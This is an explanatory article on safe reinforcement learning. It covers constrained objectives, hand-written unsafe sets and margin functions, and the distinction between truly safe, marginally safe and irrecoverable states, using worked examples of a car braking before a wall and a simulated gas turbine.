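# Human-Specified Safe States and Conservative Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning

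## Learning by trial and error, and what counts as a safety violation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by acting, observing what follows and adjusting its behaviour. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and it learns to collect as much reward as possible without being shown the right move. Engineers have applied the method to games, robot control, data-centre cooling and the fine-tuning of language models. A program that learns this way makes mistakes, and some of them break things or hurt people, so a subfield called safe reinforcement learning studies how to limit the damage. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning to maximise expected reward while respecting safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Safety during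 learning and safety during deployment are very different demands, and the definition covers either or both.

In one family of methods, people declare which situations are unacceptable, a program turns that declaration into a set of states, and a separate, cautious controller takes over whenever the learning program comes too close to that set.

### A car and a wall

In a simple example, a car drives straight towards a wall d metres away at v metres per second. Once a second, it can speed up by 1 m/s, keep its speed, or slow down by 1 m/s. Its speed changes immediately, and it travels at the new speed for the rest of the second. It cannot reverse. If d falls to zero or below, the car has hit the wall.

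The program that drives the car is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is the *environment*. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes their interaction as a loop in which the agent picks an action, the environment responds with a new observation, and the agent updates its picture of the situation before picking again. The *state* is the information that describes the situation, here the pair (d, v). The *action* is one of the three choices. A *transition* is the move from one state to the next. In the car example, arithmetic gives the next state, so accelerating from (7, 2) leads to (4, 3). In general, transitions are probabilistic, since a wet road might sometimes make the brakes slip. The probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s is written P(s′ | s, a).

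The state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future, a requirement called the Markov property. A car's distance from the wall is not enough, because a car four metres away is in no danger at rest but in considerable danger at 3 m/s.

Suppose the task is to park one metre from the wall, quickly. The reward is −1 for every second until the car stands still at d = 1. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The *return* is the sum of rewards over a run, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The car's return needs no discount. The fastest safe run from ten metres, starting at rest, takes six seconds:

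| Second | Action | Speed afterwards (m/s) | Distance afterwards (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accelerate | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | accelerate | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | accelerate | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | brake | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | brake | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | brake | 0 | 1 |

Its return is −6. A cautious policy that moves at 1 m/s takes ten seconds and has a return of −10. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from each state onwards. Under the fast policy, the value of (4, 3) is −3. The value of (7, 2) is −4, which is the reward of −1 for one second plus the value of the next state, (4, 3). Many learning algorithms estimate these values from experience. States, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and the discount factor together make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of the field.

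If a crash only ends the run, the best return available under this reward is −4, which the agent gets by flooring the accelerator and hitting the wall in four seconds. Adding a penalty for crashing, say −100, puts the policies in the right order, but it does not protect the car while the agent is still learning.

### Why learning does damage

The agent begins without knowing the transitions or the rewards, so it has to explore to learn them, taking actions that do not currently look best. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that exploration is dangerous because the agent does not understand where those actions lead, and that the usual exploration methods do not try to avoid danger. The most common method, epsilon-greedy, picks the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε.

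A penalty of −100 influences an agent only after the agent has received it. Model-free agents learn which actions lead to reward without building a predictive model of the environment. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) explains that such an agent, without prior knowledge, avoids a catastrophic action only if it has already tried that action or a similar one. In three Atari games, the researchers defined certain outcomes as catastrophic, such as letting the paddle in Pong drift near the bottom of the screen. An agent without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

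A single catastrophe was also not enough to teach the agent to avoid them permanently. In Pong, the researchers set the penalty for a catastrophe higher than anything the agent could otherwise earn, and the rate of catastrophes fell but levelled off above zero. They traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which the network forgot what it had learned about the catastrophe and had to cause it again to relearn it. This finding concerns the algorithms of 2017 and might not apply to others, but any algorithm that learns to avoid catastrophes by trial and error has to cause at least one first.

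Continued exploration does harm even after the agent has learned everything. For example, a car might already know the fast policy but still act at random one time in ten, choosing evenly among the three actions. At (4, 3) and for the next two seconds, any action except braking ends in the wall. The chance of a wrong action is 1 in 15 each time, so about 19% of these approaches end in a crash. States like (4, 3), where a right action exists but a single wrong one is fatal, are called marginally safe in a later section.

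Much of learning theory avoids this difficulty by assumption. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that formal guarantees for trial-and-error algorithms usually rest on one of two assumptions: either no action has irreversible effects, or someone resets the agent after each run. The reset assumption holds for a simulated car but not for a real one.

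### A limit on average cost, or no unsafe state at all

A penalty mixes safety and task performance in one number. The most widespread alternative keeps them apart. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost function c and a limit ξ, and asks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, c(s_t)\Big] \le \xi .$$

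The left side is the expected return, and the constraint caps the expected total cost, which has its own discount factor γ_c. If people have declared an *unsafe set* of states, c can be 1 inside the set and 0 outside it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to write a safety constraint. Expected total cost is among the most popular, partly because cost then has the same mathematical form as reward and the same algorithms can handle both.

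A *state-wise* constraint is stricter. In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) require every transition to stay within its limit. In their example, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface, and one broken glass violates the constraint even if the average over many glasses is good. For the car, the constraint requires d to stay above zero in every second of every run.

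The car example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose each crash has a cost of 1 instead of a penalty in the reward, costs are undiscounted, and the limit on expected cost is 0.1. One policy follows the fast run to (4, 3), then brakes with probability 0.9 and accelerates into the wall with probability 0.1. Its expected cost is 0.1, so it meets the constraint. Its expected return is 0.9 × (−6) + 0.1 × (−4) = −5.8, which beats the −6 of the policy that never crashes. No policy within the limit does better. An optimal policy for the constrained problem therefore crashes in about 100 of every 1,000 runs, because the limit allows some crashes and crashing happens to save time.

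An average over starting states can also hide one from which the policy always crashes. Suppose nine runs in ten start at rest from ten metres and one in ten starts at (4, 3). The timid policy pulls away, holds whatever speed it has and brakes at one metre. It parks perfectly from rest but always crashes from (4, 3). The expected cost over all starts is again 0.1, so the constraint holds. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) criticises the standard formulation mainly for this averaging over initial states. Discounting can also hide a crash, because with γ_c = 0.99 a crash in second 300 counts for only about 0.05, and a policy certain to crash at that moment would still satisfy the constraint.

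A constraint on probability falls between the two. It requires the agent to stay out of the unsafe set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. For the car, this is equivalent to a limit on expected undiscounted cost, because a crash ends the run and the cost is never more than 1. The two constraints differ when an agent can stay in the unsafe set. A robot that enters a forbidden zone in one run out of a hundred, and stays for twenty steps, has a 1% chance of any violation but an expected cost of 0.2. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps, so a cap on the expected number also caps the probability, though the actual probability is sometimes far below that cap. A suitable cost limit can therefore imply the probabilistic constraint, but the two formulations are not equivalent, as *Towards Probabilistically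 Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

In theory, setting the limit to zero closes the gap, because costs cannot be negative and an expected total of zero therefore rules out any run with a crash. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue for a zero limit wherever a violation would be catastrophic, and criticise the common use of positive limits, such as the 25 often used in the benchmark Safety Gymnasium. They accept positive limits for things like battery use or wear, where some cost is tolerable.

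The choice of formula matters, but an algorithm may not reach zero violations even when the formula requires it. One standard approach, the Lagrangian method, subtracts the cost, multiplied by an adjustable weight, from the reward. Wagner and colleagues report that the policy is unsafe when the weight is small and too cautious to finish the task when it is large. Zhao and colleagues describe standard algorithms that keep violating the constraint when the limit is set at zero.

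### Safe at the end, or safe all along

Training produces a long sequence of policies. *Safety after training* requires only the final policy to satisfy the constraint, while *safety during training* requires every policy to satisfy it, including the first, untrained one.

Much of the literature focuses on making the final policy safe. Wagner and colleagues assume that training happens in simulation or in a controlled setting that contains the damage. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm that begins with an estimation phase in which policies may be unsafe. With high probability, every later policy is safe, so the total violation stays below a fixed bound however long training continues. This is a strong guarantee if early violations only dent a test vehicle, but it is inadequate if they harm patients. Stricter work, including *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement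 Learning* (2023), requires constraints to hold with probability 1 even while the agent learns. That paper names planetary exploration and healthcare as applications.

Zhao and colleagues observe that agents allowed to violate constraints during training explore more widely, which helps them find better policies, and that training them takes fewer assumptions about the environment. The stricter demand, safety during training, usually requires substantial prior knowledge.

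Suppose there are two possible worlds, one where d = 0 is a brick wall and one where it is a painted line with a bonus behind it. Everything the car can experience while d is positive is the same in both, so no algorithm can treat them differently until the car has crossed d = 0 once, which in the first world is already a violation. An agent could refuse every action it has not tried, but then it would never move. Plaut and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" for an agent that can learn only by trying actions directly. García and Fernández had already pointed out that random exploration has to visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable.

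So the knowledge has to come from outside, such as from equations for how the system moves, a simulator, a record of past behaviour, or an initial policy that is already safe. Zhao and colleagues find that each theoretical guarantee in their survey depends on assuming some knowledge of this kind, and that weaker assumptions give weaker guarantees. For the car, the equations of motion and the meaning of d = 0 are enough to work out every safe action in advance. Nobody has equations that simple for a humanoid robot, and Saunders and colleagues doubt that a simulator can reproduce how people react to a machine, which matters because tasks among people are the most dangerous.

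### What a person can supply

People can recognize some dangers, such as a wall in a car's path, without experiencing them. Saunders and colleagues build on this ability and do not formally define "catastrophic" actions, such as hitting a pedestrian. They use the term for any action a human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. The overseer tolerates merely poor actions, such as driving slowly, while the agent learns.

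Human knowledge helps only if it applies beyond the cases a person has looked at. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that may ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor could have avoided one with certainty. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn, and an answer given for one situation is nearly as good in similar ones, then the gap between the agent's performance and the mentor's can shrink towards zero, and so can the agent's rate of asking.

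Methods built on human-specified safe states try to get that reach by turning judgements into a set of states. For the car, a person declares d ≤ 0 unsafe. The agent keeps its *task policy*, which learns to park quickly, and adds a *conservative policy* designed only for safety, which here always brakes. A *takeover rule* checks each proposed action before the car carries it out. If the car could no longer stop in time after that action, the conservative policy acts instead. At (4, 3) the rule blocks coasting and accelerating but allows braking, so it leaves the fast run in the table unchanged and prevents the crashes from random exploration. Besides the declared set, the rule needs the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the car can still stop in time. In this example, simple arithmetic is enough to compute it.

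Most systems have to learn that part from data. In Recovery RL, a 2021 method that Zhao and colleagues describe, a *safety critic* learns from previously collected data to estimate how likely an action is to lead to a violation soon. If the critic rates the task policy's action as unsafe, a recovery policy takes over, which is trained on the same data to keep that risk low. Such a critic is not guaranteed to detect every dangerous action, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that some violations during training are inevitable.

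## Writing a set of unsafe states by hand

The most direct way to get an unsafe set is for a designer to write it down. If the environment has few states, a list is enough. In a grid world, a simulated board on which the agent moves one square at a time, the designer can list the squares that contain lava. Anyone can check the list, and a program only has to look up the current square to tell whether it is unsafe.

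A robot arm's joints can take infinitely many positions, so the designer cannot list every unsafe state. The designer instead needs a predicate, a yes-or-no test that can be applied to any state. For the car, the predicate is d ≤ 0.

### Inequalities on measured variables

Most hand-written predicates compare a sensor reading with a limit. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) lists such limits for four simulated machines. A cart that balances a pole has to stay between two points on its track, and a walking robot has to keep its joint angles within a range and the force on its feet below a maximum. A single coefficient between 0 and 1 sets how hard the limits are to meet. In the benchmark *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), one joint of a robot finger can reach ±20°, but the designers chose to restrict it to ±10°.

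In buildings, the variables are temperatures and loads. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets constraints that keep people comfortable and stop equipment from breaking, and splits them into hard constraints and soft ones, which designers can include in the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings, where some constraints applied to the agent's actions and others to future sensor readings. A policy can be built so that it always respects the limits on its own actions, but it can only predict whether a temperature will stay in range. Most unsafe sets consist of conditions like the temperature limit.

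### From a yes-or-no test to a margin

The predicate d ≤ 0 is false both for a car one centimetre from the wall and for a car a hundred metres away. A *margin function* h(s) instead returns a number that is positive outside the unsafe set and shrinks as the state approaches it. For the car, h = d. Authors differ on whether a margin of exactly zero is still safe, but for the car it is a crash.

The margin is usually the signed distance to the unsafe set, as *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) notes. This is the distance to the edge of the set, with a minus sign inside it. For a round pillar, it is the distance to the centre minus the radius, so a robot 5 m from the centre of a pillar with a 2 m radius has a margin of 3 m. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, use a similar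 function for a robot arm that must avoid certain objects. They take the smallest distance between those objects and any part of the arm, including whatever it is holding, and subtract a minimum permitted distance.

With several constraints, the combined margin is the smallest of the individual ones. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) uses this rule for a whole field of round obstacles. Another example comes from Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, who trained a four-legged robot on real floors. To prevent falls, they limited the forward or backward tilt of its body (pitch) to 15° and its sideways tilt (roll) to 30°:

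$$h(s) = \min\big(15^\circ - |\text{pitch}|,\; 30^\circ - |\text{roll}|\big)$$

| Pitch | Roll | Pitch margin | Roll margin | Combined margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4° | 10° | 11° | 20° | 11° |
| −12° | 10° | 3° | 20° | 3° |
| 4° | 28° | 11° | 2° | 2° |
| 17° | 10° | −2° | 20° | −2° |

The minimum is positive only if every margin is positive. An average would not work, because in the last row it would be +9° even though the robot has already exceeded the pitch limit.

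Ha and colleagues used this margin as a constraint during training, with the Lagrangian method and no conservative policy. In simulation, the robot fell about 40 times while learning, compared with more than 100 without a safety term. It fell even less often with a fixed penalty at the best possible weight, but finding that weight takes too many training runs to be feasible on a real robot.

*Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (Molnar and Ames, 2023) handles other logical combinations in the same way, using the minimum for AND, the maximum for OR and a change of sign for NOT. A robot avoids a rectangular box if it is left of, right of, above or below the box, so its margin is the largest of the four. The cart with the pole also has an OR rule, which requires the pole to be well away from upright or moving slowly. *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions*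 (2025) extends the method to rules that require a given number of constraints from a longer list to hold.

Taking the minimum of several margins can cause problems when their units differ. For example, the minimum of a 5-degree tilt margin and a 0.3-metre distance margin is 0.3. If the distance is measured in centimetres, its margin is 30 and the minimum becomes 5. The sign stays the same, so the unsafe set does not change, but a takeover rule that acts below a certain margin would act at different times. Molnar and Ames suggest rescaling the margins, for example to between −1 and 1.

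The minimum also has a sharp corner wherever the smallest margin changes from one constraint to another. A controller that uses the slope of h can make its commands jump there, and motors may not follow the jump accurately. Molnar and Ames therefore replace the minimum of N margins with a smooth approximation:

$$h(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\kappa h_i(s)}$$

A larger κ brings the formula's result closer to the true minimum. With κ = 1 and two margins of 3°, the result is about 2.3°. The formula is conservative because its result never exceeds the true minimum. The matching formula for OR overestimates the margin and can label an unsafe state safe unless the designer subtracts a buffer.

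### Rules that depend on history

Some rules concern the order of events. Suppose a hospital robot must never enter the sterile room before it has visited the disinfection station. Two robots at the sterile room's door can have the same position and speed when only one of them has visited the station and is allowed in. No set of positions and speeds can express this rule, because they don't record whether a robot has visited the station.

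The designer can add the missing information with a *finite-state machine*, a small program that is always in one of a fixed number of internal states. It runs beside the environment, reads a label for each new situation (such as "A" or "B") and moves to its next state according to a table. The hospital rule needs three states:

| Machine state | No label | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀: A not yet visited | q₀ | q₁ | q₂ |
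| q₁: A visited | q₁ | q₁ | q₁ |
| q₂: rule broken | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ |

The machine starts in q₀. If the robot goes from the corridor to A, back to the corridor and then to B, the machine passes through q₀, q₁, q₁ and q₁, and no violation occurs. If the robot goes from the corridor straight to B, the machine moves to q₂ and stays there, even if the robot disinfects itself afterwards.

The state of the combined system is the pair (s, q), where s is the state of the environment and q is the state of the machine. The unsafe set contains every pair in which q is q₂. If the robot can be in 100 positions, the combined system has 300 states, of which 100 are unsafe. The rule about history is now expressed as a set of states, so it can also have a margin. The margin is the distance to the sterile room in q₀, any fixed positive number in q₁, and negative in q₂. The same construction lets a program block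 an action before it breaks the rule, a technique called shielding that a later section covers.

Writing out the table also exposes gaps in the rule. If the disinfection station is just inside the sterile room, the robot reaches A and B at the same time, and someone has to decide whether that counts as "before".

In *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024) built machines like this by hand and trained agents on a sequence of them. In a grid world based on the game Minecraft, the first machines forbid contact with lava or a monster called a creeper. A later one permits contact with lava once the agent has collected wood and taken it to a workbench, where it could build a bridge. The last also permits contact with the creeper once the agent has collected wood and iron and visited a smithing table. Training with each new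 machine starts from the values the agent learned under earlier ones, so the agent does not have to relearn that lava is dangerous.

Over ten runs, agents trained on the full sequence earned about as much reward as ordinary reinforcement learning. Agents trained only on the last machine earned less and broke the rules more often. Ordinary reinforcement learning and a method that penalises states shortly before a violation both caused orders of magnitude more violations than training on the full sequence. In the shooting game ViZDoom, where the agent sees only raw images, training on the sequence again led to the fewest violations of the methods compared. A third experiment fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to spot insecure network code, but it measured reward and not violations.

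These machines penalise violations but do not prevent them, so the agent can still fall into lava while it learns. Omi and colleagues prove that the best policy is also the safest one for any penalty below the ordinary reward. But their proof treats the task reward as constant, so it does not cover a task in which one risky step gives much more reward than the others. In their ViZDoom runs, a larger penalty reduced violations during training. The method also depends on labels that the agent can detect, and if the detector misses the lava, the machine does not register the violation.

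### Deriving the rules from ordinary language

Designers can also write such rules as formulas in linear temporal logic, which adds words like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Software then builds the state machine from the formulas. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method and penalizes each violation during training.

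The formulas are easy to get wrong. The hospital rule is ¬B W A, "not B, weakly until A". The ordinary "until", ¬B U A, also requires the robot to visit A eventually, so a robot that never leaves the corridor would break the rule.

People who know the dangers of a workplace rarely know temporal logic, so researchers have tried to automate the translation from ordinary language. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, trained a system on more than 200,000 requirements from thirteen fields, including aerospace and medical devices. A checker confirmed that 86% of its formulas were neither contradictory nor true of every possible run, but only 28% had the same meaning as the reference formula. The check cannot detect a formula that is coherent but expresses the wrong rule. Both hospital formulas, for example, would pass it.

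Other results vary widely. In *LTLGuard* (2026), the small language model Mistral-7B translated 7.1% of requirements correctly by itself and 40.0% with symbolic tools and relevant examples. Dantas and Nowroozi (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, cite a benchmark on which language models correctly translated between 24.8% and 34.2% of descriptions into a formal planning language. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports perfect or nearly perfect results on most of its requirements, but a few failed persistently. In one of these, only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. The models often wrote a formula that covered the speaker but not the listeners, or the reverse. A similar omission in a safety rule would leave a danger outside the unsafe set. These studies use different requirements and target languages,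 so their percentages are not directly comparable. *MENTOR* (2026), which translates written manuals into rules for software agents and is the subject of a later section, also cannot guarantee a correct translation.

A language model can also write the predicate as computer code. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) gives a model a description of the constraint and the sensor readings, and asks for a function that returns 1 for unsafe states and 0 for the rest. The prompt includes the instruction to be "a little more conservative" and allows near-violations to count as unsafe. The resulting set includes near-violations as well as actual violations, so counting entries into it would overstate the number of violations. *From Text to Trajectory* (2024) instead learns a cost function from sentences about whole runs. Its agents still violated constraints,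 but less often than agents with the standard cost function.

Another option is to show a model the scene and ask whether it breaks the rule. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models on 500 camera observations of a robot arm. Half of the observations showed a failure, such as the arm having knocked over an object it was supposed to avoid. The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the failures and 95.2% of the safe scenes. Two models recognised no failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B recognised 85.6% of the failures but wrongly flagged almost two thirds of the safe scenes.

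The researchers concluded that these judgements were too unreliable to define an unsafe set, and went back to training their system on hand-written distances. The system still takes instructions in words, such as "avoid the milk box", and overrides the arm when it predicts a violation. In a task where the arm had to pick up and place a block, collisions fell from 76% of runs to 46%. In a separate test, the controller steered towards one object at a time. The arm hit the forbidden object in 26% of runs and touched a permitted object in 74%, so the instruction had an effect. With objects the system had not been trained on, the collision rate rose to 52%.

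### Where hand-written sets fail

A predicate is useless if no sensor measures its variable. In the block-stacking task of Tabbara and colleagues, the conservative policy sometimes moved the arm partly or completely out of the main camera's view, so the images no longer showed the full position the system needed to judge whether an action was safe. Slow damage to physical machines presents the same problem. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* notes that operators are unlikely to have readings of motor wear or build-up in a pipe.

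Even a measured variable may only approximate the real concern. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) limits the speed of a robot's hip joint to 2.0 radians per second to prevent "dangerous leg swinging". This rule counts a leg that hits someone's shin at 1.9 as safe and a leg that swings through empty air at 2.1 as a violation, because it doesn't include what the leg might hit. Tabbara and colleagues similarly point out that no fixed distance captures the danger of spilled liquids or unstable stacks.

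Designers also leave dangers out. The tilt limits of Ha and colleagues describe falling, but their robot often got tangled in its cables as it walked and turned, and its jerky exploration wore down the motors. Both problems can occur within the tilt limits. The team addressed them by hanging the cables from a rod above the robot and smoothing the motor commands, not by changing the written constraint. People omit some dangers because they seem too obvious to mention. According to the 2020 investigation, operators and product managers often assume safety constraints without specifying them.

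Finally, Molnar and Ames point out that constraints can conflict. A controller may be able to satisfy each one separately when no single action satisfies them all. Suppose the car is again in state (4, 3), 4 m from the wall and moving at 3 m/s, with a lorry 1 m behind it moving at a constant 3 m/s. One constraint forbids hitting the wall and the other forbids letting the gap to the lorry close. Any action except braking leads to the car hitting the wall, but if the car brakes to 2 m/s, the lorry hits it within the second. Every available action therefore leads to a crash, but the written set of unsafe states does not include this state, because the two margins are 4 m and 1 m and their minimum is positive.

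## Truly safe, marginally safe and irrecoverable states

A car can be outside the declared unsafe set and still be certain to crash. Suppose the unsafe set is d ≤ 0, where d is the distance to a wall. A car 6 m from the wall at 4 m/s, in state (6, 4), is outside this set by 6 m, but braking, its best option, takes it to 3 m, then 1 m, then into the wall. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) points out that a controller therefore cannot rely on avoiding the unsafe set one step at a time, because it may reach a state from which no action can avoid it.

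### Four kinds of state

An *irrecoverable* state is outside the unsafe set, but every policy eventually leads from it into that set. In a *recoverable* state, at least one policy keeps the agent out of the unsafe set from then on. The recoverable states form the recoverable set, which control theorists call the viability kernel.

A recoverable state is *truly safe* if every action leads to another recoverable state, so an agent can take one random step and still avoid a violation afterwards. It is *marginally safe* if at least one action leads out of the recoverable set, so a single random step can make a violation inevitable. Every state is therefore unsafe, irrecoverable, marginally safe or truly safe.

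A program can sort the states by working backwards from the unsafe set, provided it knows the dynamics, meaning which state follows each action:

$$U_0 = \text{the unsafe set}, \qquad U_{k+1} = U_k \cup \{\, s : \text{every action in } s \text{ leads into } U_k \,\}$$

U_k contains the unsafe states and all states from which a violation within k steps is unavoidable. When a round adds no new states, the program has found all the irrecoverable states, and the rest are recoverable. Checking each action once in each recoverable state then separates the truly safe states from the marginally safe ones.

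For the car at 4 m/s, with distances in whole metres, the recursion runs like this:

| Round | Lost at 4 m/s | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | d ≤ 0 | The car has hit the wall. |
| 1 | d ≤ 3 | Even a braking car travels 3 m in the next second. |
| 2 | d ≤ 5 | Braking from 4 or 5 m leads to (1, 3) or (2, 3), both lost since round 1. |
| 3 | d ≤ 6 | Braking from 6 m leads to (3, 3), lost since round 2. |
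| 4 | d ≤ 6 | Braking from 7 m leads to (4, 3), from which the car can still stop. |

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) uses a recursion of this kind for runs of fixed length, counting back from the last step, so its sets depend on the time left. If the run ends in two seconds, the car at (6, 4) does not count as irrecoverable, because after two seconds of braking it is still 1 m from the wall.

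The car is simple enough for a formula. Its speed changes before its position, so braking from speed v covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 metres, and a state is recoverable if

$$d > \frac{v(v-1)}{2}.$$

The most dangerous action is to accelerate, which uses up v + 1 metres and leaves the car at speed v + 1. The new state is recoverable if d − (v + 1) > (v + 1)v/2, so the original state is truly safe if

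$$d > \frac{(v+1)(v+2)}{2}.$$

| Speed (m/s) | Irrecoverable | Marginally safe | Truly safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 < d ≤ 1 | d > 1 |
| 1 | none | 0 < d ≤ 3 | d > 3 |
| 2 | 0 < d ≤ 1 | 1 < d ≤ 6 | d > 6 |
| 3 | 0 < d ≤ 3 | 3 < d ≤ 10 | d > 10 |
| 4 | 0 < d ≤ 6 | 6 < d ≤ 15 | d > 15 |
| 5 | 0 < d ≤ 10 | 10 < d ≤ 21 | d > 21 |

The fast run from ten metres starts in truly safe states, but every state from (4, 3) onwards is marginally safe. Even the parked car is only marginally safe, because accelerating from one metre takes it into the wall. An agent that avoided all marginally safe states could never park where the task requires, so it must be able to enter them, and something must ensure that it then acts correctly.

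The recursion has to check every action in every state. This is easy for a car described by two variables, but each extra variable multiplies the number of states. Most methods therefore approximate the recoverable set with a learned value function.

### Why a warning distance starts too late

Suppose a person is asked to mark the states that are close to danger and answers "within 5 metres of the wall". At 4 m/s, the car is already too close to stop at 6 m, so its state is irrecoverable before it reaches this band. The marginally safe states at that speed, where an intervention would still help, run from 7 to 15 m, all outside the band. At 1 m/s, the same band is too cautious, because the car is truly safe at 4 and 5 m.

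The band can also fail at speeds where it seems wide enough, because the car can go from outside the band to an irrecoverable state in one step. A warning at 5 m gives a car moving at 3 m/s more than the 4 m it needs to stop. But a car at (7, 3) that accelerates lands at (3, 4), which is irrecoverable.

A time-based rule does better but still fails at higher speeds. A two-second rule warns when d ≤ 2v. At 4 m/s, it warns at 8 m, just in time to brake. At 6 m/s, it warns at 12 m, but the car's state became irrecoverable at 15 m. The rule fails because its warning distance grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed.

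People can see how near something is, but recoverability also depends on speed, the brakes and how often the controller can act. The margin alone therefore doesn't determine whether a state is marginally safe. The state (15, 4) has a margin of 15 m and is marginally safe, while (2, 0) has a margin of 2 m and is truly safe. A person may be confident that hitting the wall is unacceptable and still misjudge the last point at which braking can prevent it, so that point is better computed or learned from the dynamics.

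The time between checks affects which states are truly safe. For any set of states, *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, defines the smaller region from which the system stays inside the set for a given time, whatever the controller does. If the set is the recoverable set and the time is one step, this region is the set of truly safe states. If a supervisor checks the car only every two seconds, the car might accelerate twice between checks. From 4 m/s it would cover 11 m and reach 6 m/s, from which it needs more than 15 m to stop, so the limit rises from 15 m to 26 m.

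### A gas turbine that looks safe

*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) grades states in almost the same way. Its goal is to let a learning program explore an industrial plant without damaging it. A transition is *fatal* if its reward falls below a threshold. A state is *supercritical*, or irrecoverable, if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow. A state is *critical*, or marginally safe, if it is not supercritical but has at least one action that could be fatal or lead to a supercritical state. The remaining states are *safe*, or truly safe.

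Their test case, BurnSim, simulates a gas turbine. More fuel produces more power, but too much makes the combustion chamber hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. The state consists of the fuel level f, between 0 and 1, and the humming h. At each step the agent lowers the fuel by 0.05, keeps it or raises it by 0.05. With f′ and h′ for the values after the step, the humming and the reward are

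$$h' = \max\!\left(2f'h,\ \frac{f'}{5}\right), \qquad r = 4f'^2 - \left(\frac{h' - f'/5}{5}\right)^2 .$$

Above a fuel level of 0.5 the humming grows at every step, and below 0.5 it dies down. A reward below −1 is fatal.

These equations make it possible to follow a turbine into a supercritical state. Suppose it runs steadily at f = 0.5 with h = 0.1, and the agent raises the fuel at every step. After seven steps the fuel is at 0.85 and the humming at 0.98. The agent can still recover by cutting the fuel at every step, since the humming then peaks at about 5.7 and the reward never falls below −0.23. After an eighth increase it is too late, even if the agent cuts the fuel immediately:

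| Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (after the eighth increase) | 1.76 | 3.14 |
| 0.85 | 3.00 | 2.57 |
| 0.80 | 4.80 | 1.70 |
| 0.75 | 7.20 | 0.26 |
| 0.70 | 10.08 | −1.99 |

The eighth increase earns a reward of 3.14, far above the best policy's average of 1.166 per step, but by then the turbine can no longer avoid failure. An operator watching the reward would see nothing wrong for another three steps.

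To explore safely, Hans and colleagues combined a *safety function* with a *backup policy*, their name for a conservative policy. The safety function estimates the lowest reward that will follow if the agent takes a given action and then switches to the backup policy. In the example, at a fuel level of 0.85, the lowest reward is −0.23 for cutting the fuel and about −10.8 for raising it, so only the cut is permissible. People usually can't write this function in advance, so the program fits it to the rewards it observes while exploring.

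The researchers tried two backup policies. One was a simple rule that raises the fuel at or below 0.4 and lowers it otherwise, which stands for the basic controller that many existing plants already have. The other came from 324 transitions recorded from a teacher. To learn it, they changed the usual equation for the value of an action so that it tracks the worst future reward instead of the sum of rewards:

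$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'} \min\!\Big[\, r(s,a,s'),\ \max_{a'} Q_{\min}(s',a') \Big]$$

An action's value is the lower of its immediate reward and the worst future reward under the best later actions. When these values are exact, a state is recoverable if its best action has a value of at least −1, so the equation contains the same information as the backward recursion.

Exploration then proceeds in levels. The starting state has level 0, and each new state is one level above the state the agent reached it from. The agent tries every action the safety function permits at one level before moving to the next. This keeps it close to familiar states, where the estimates are more reliable.

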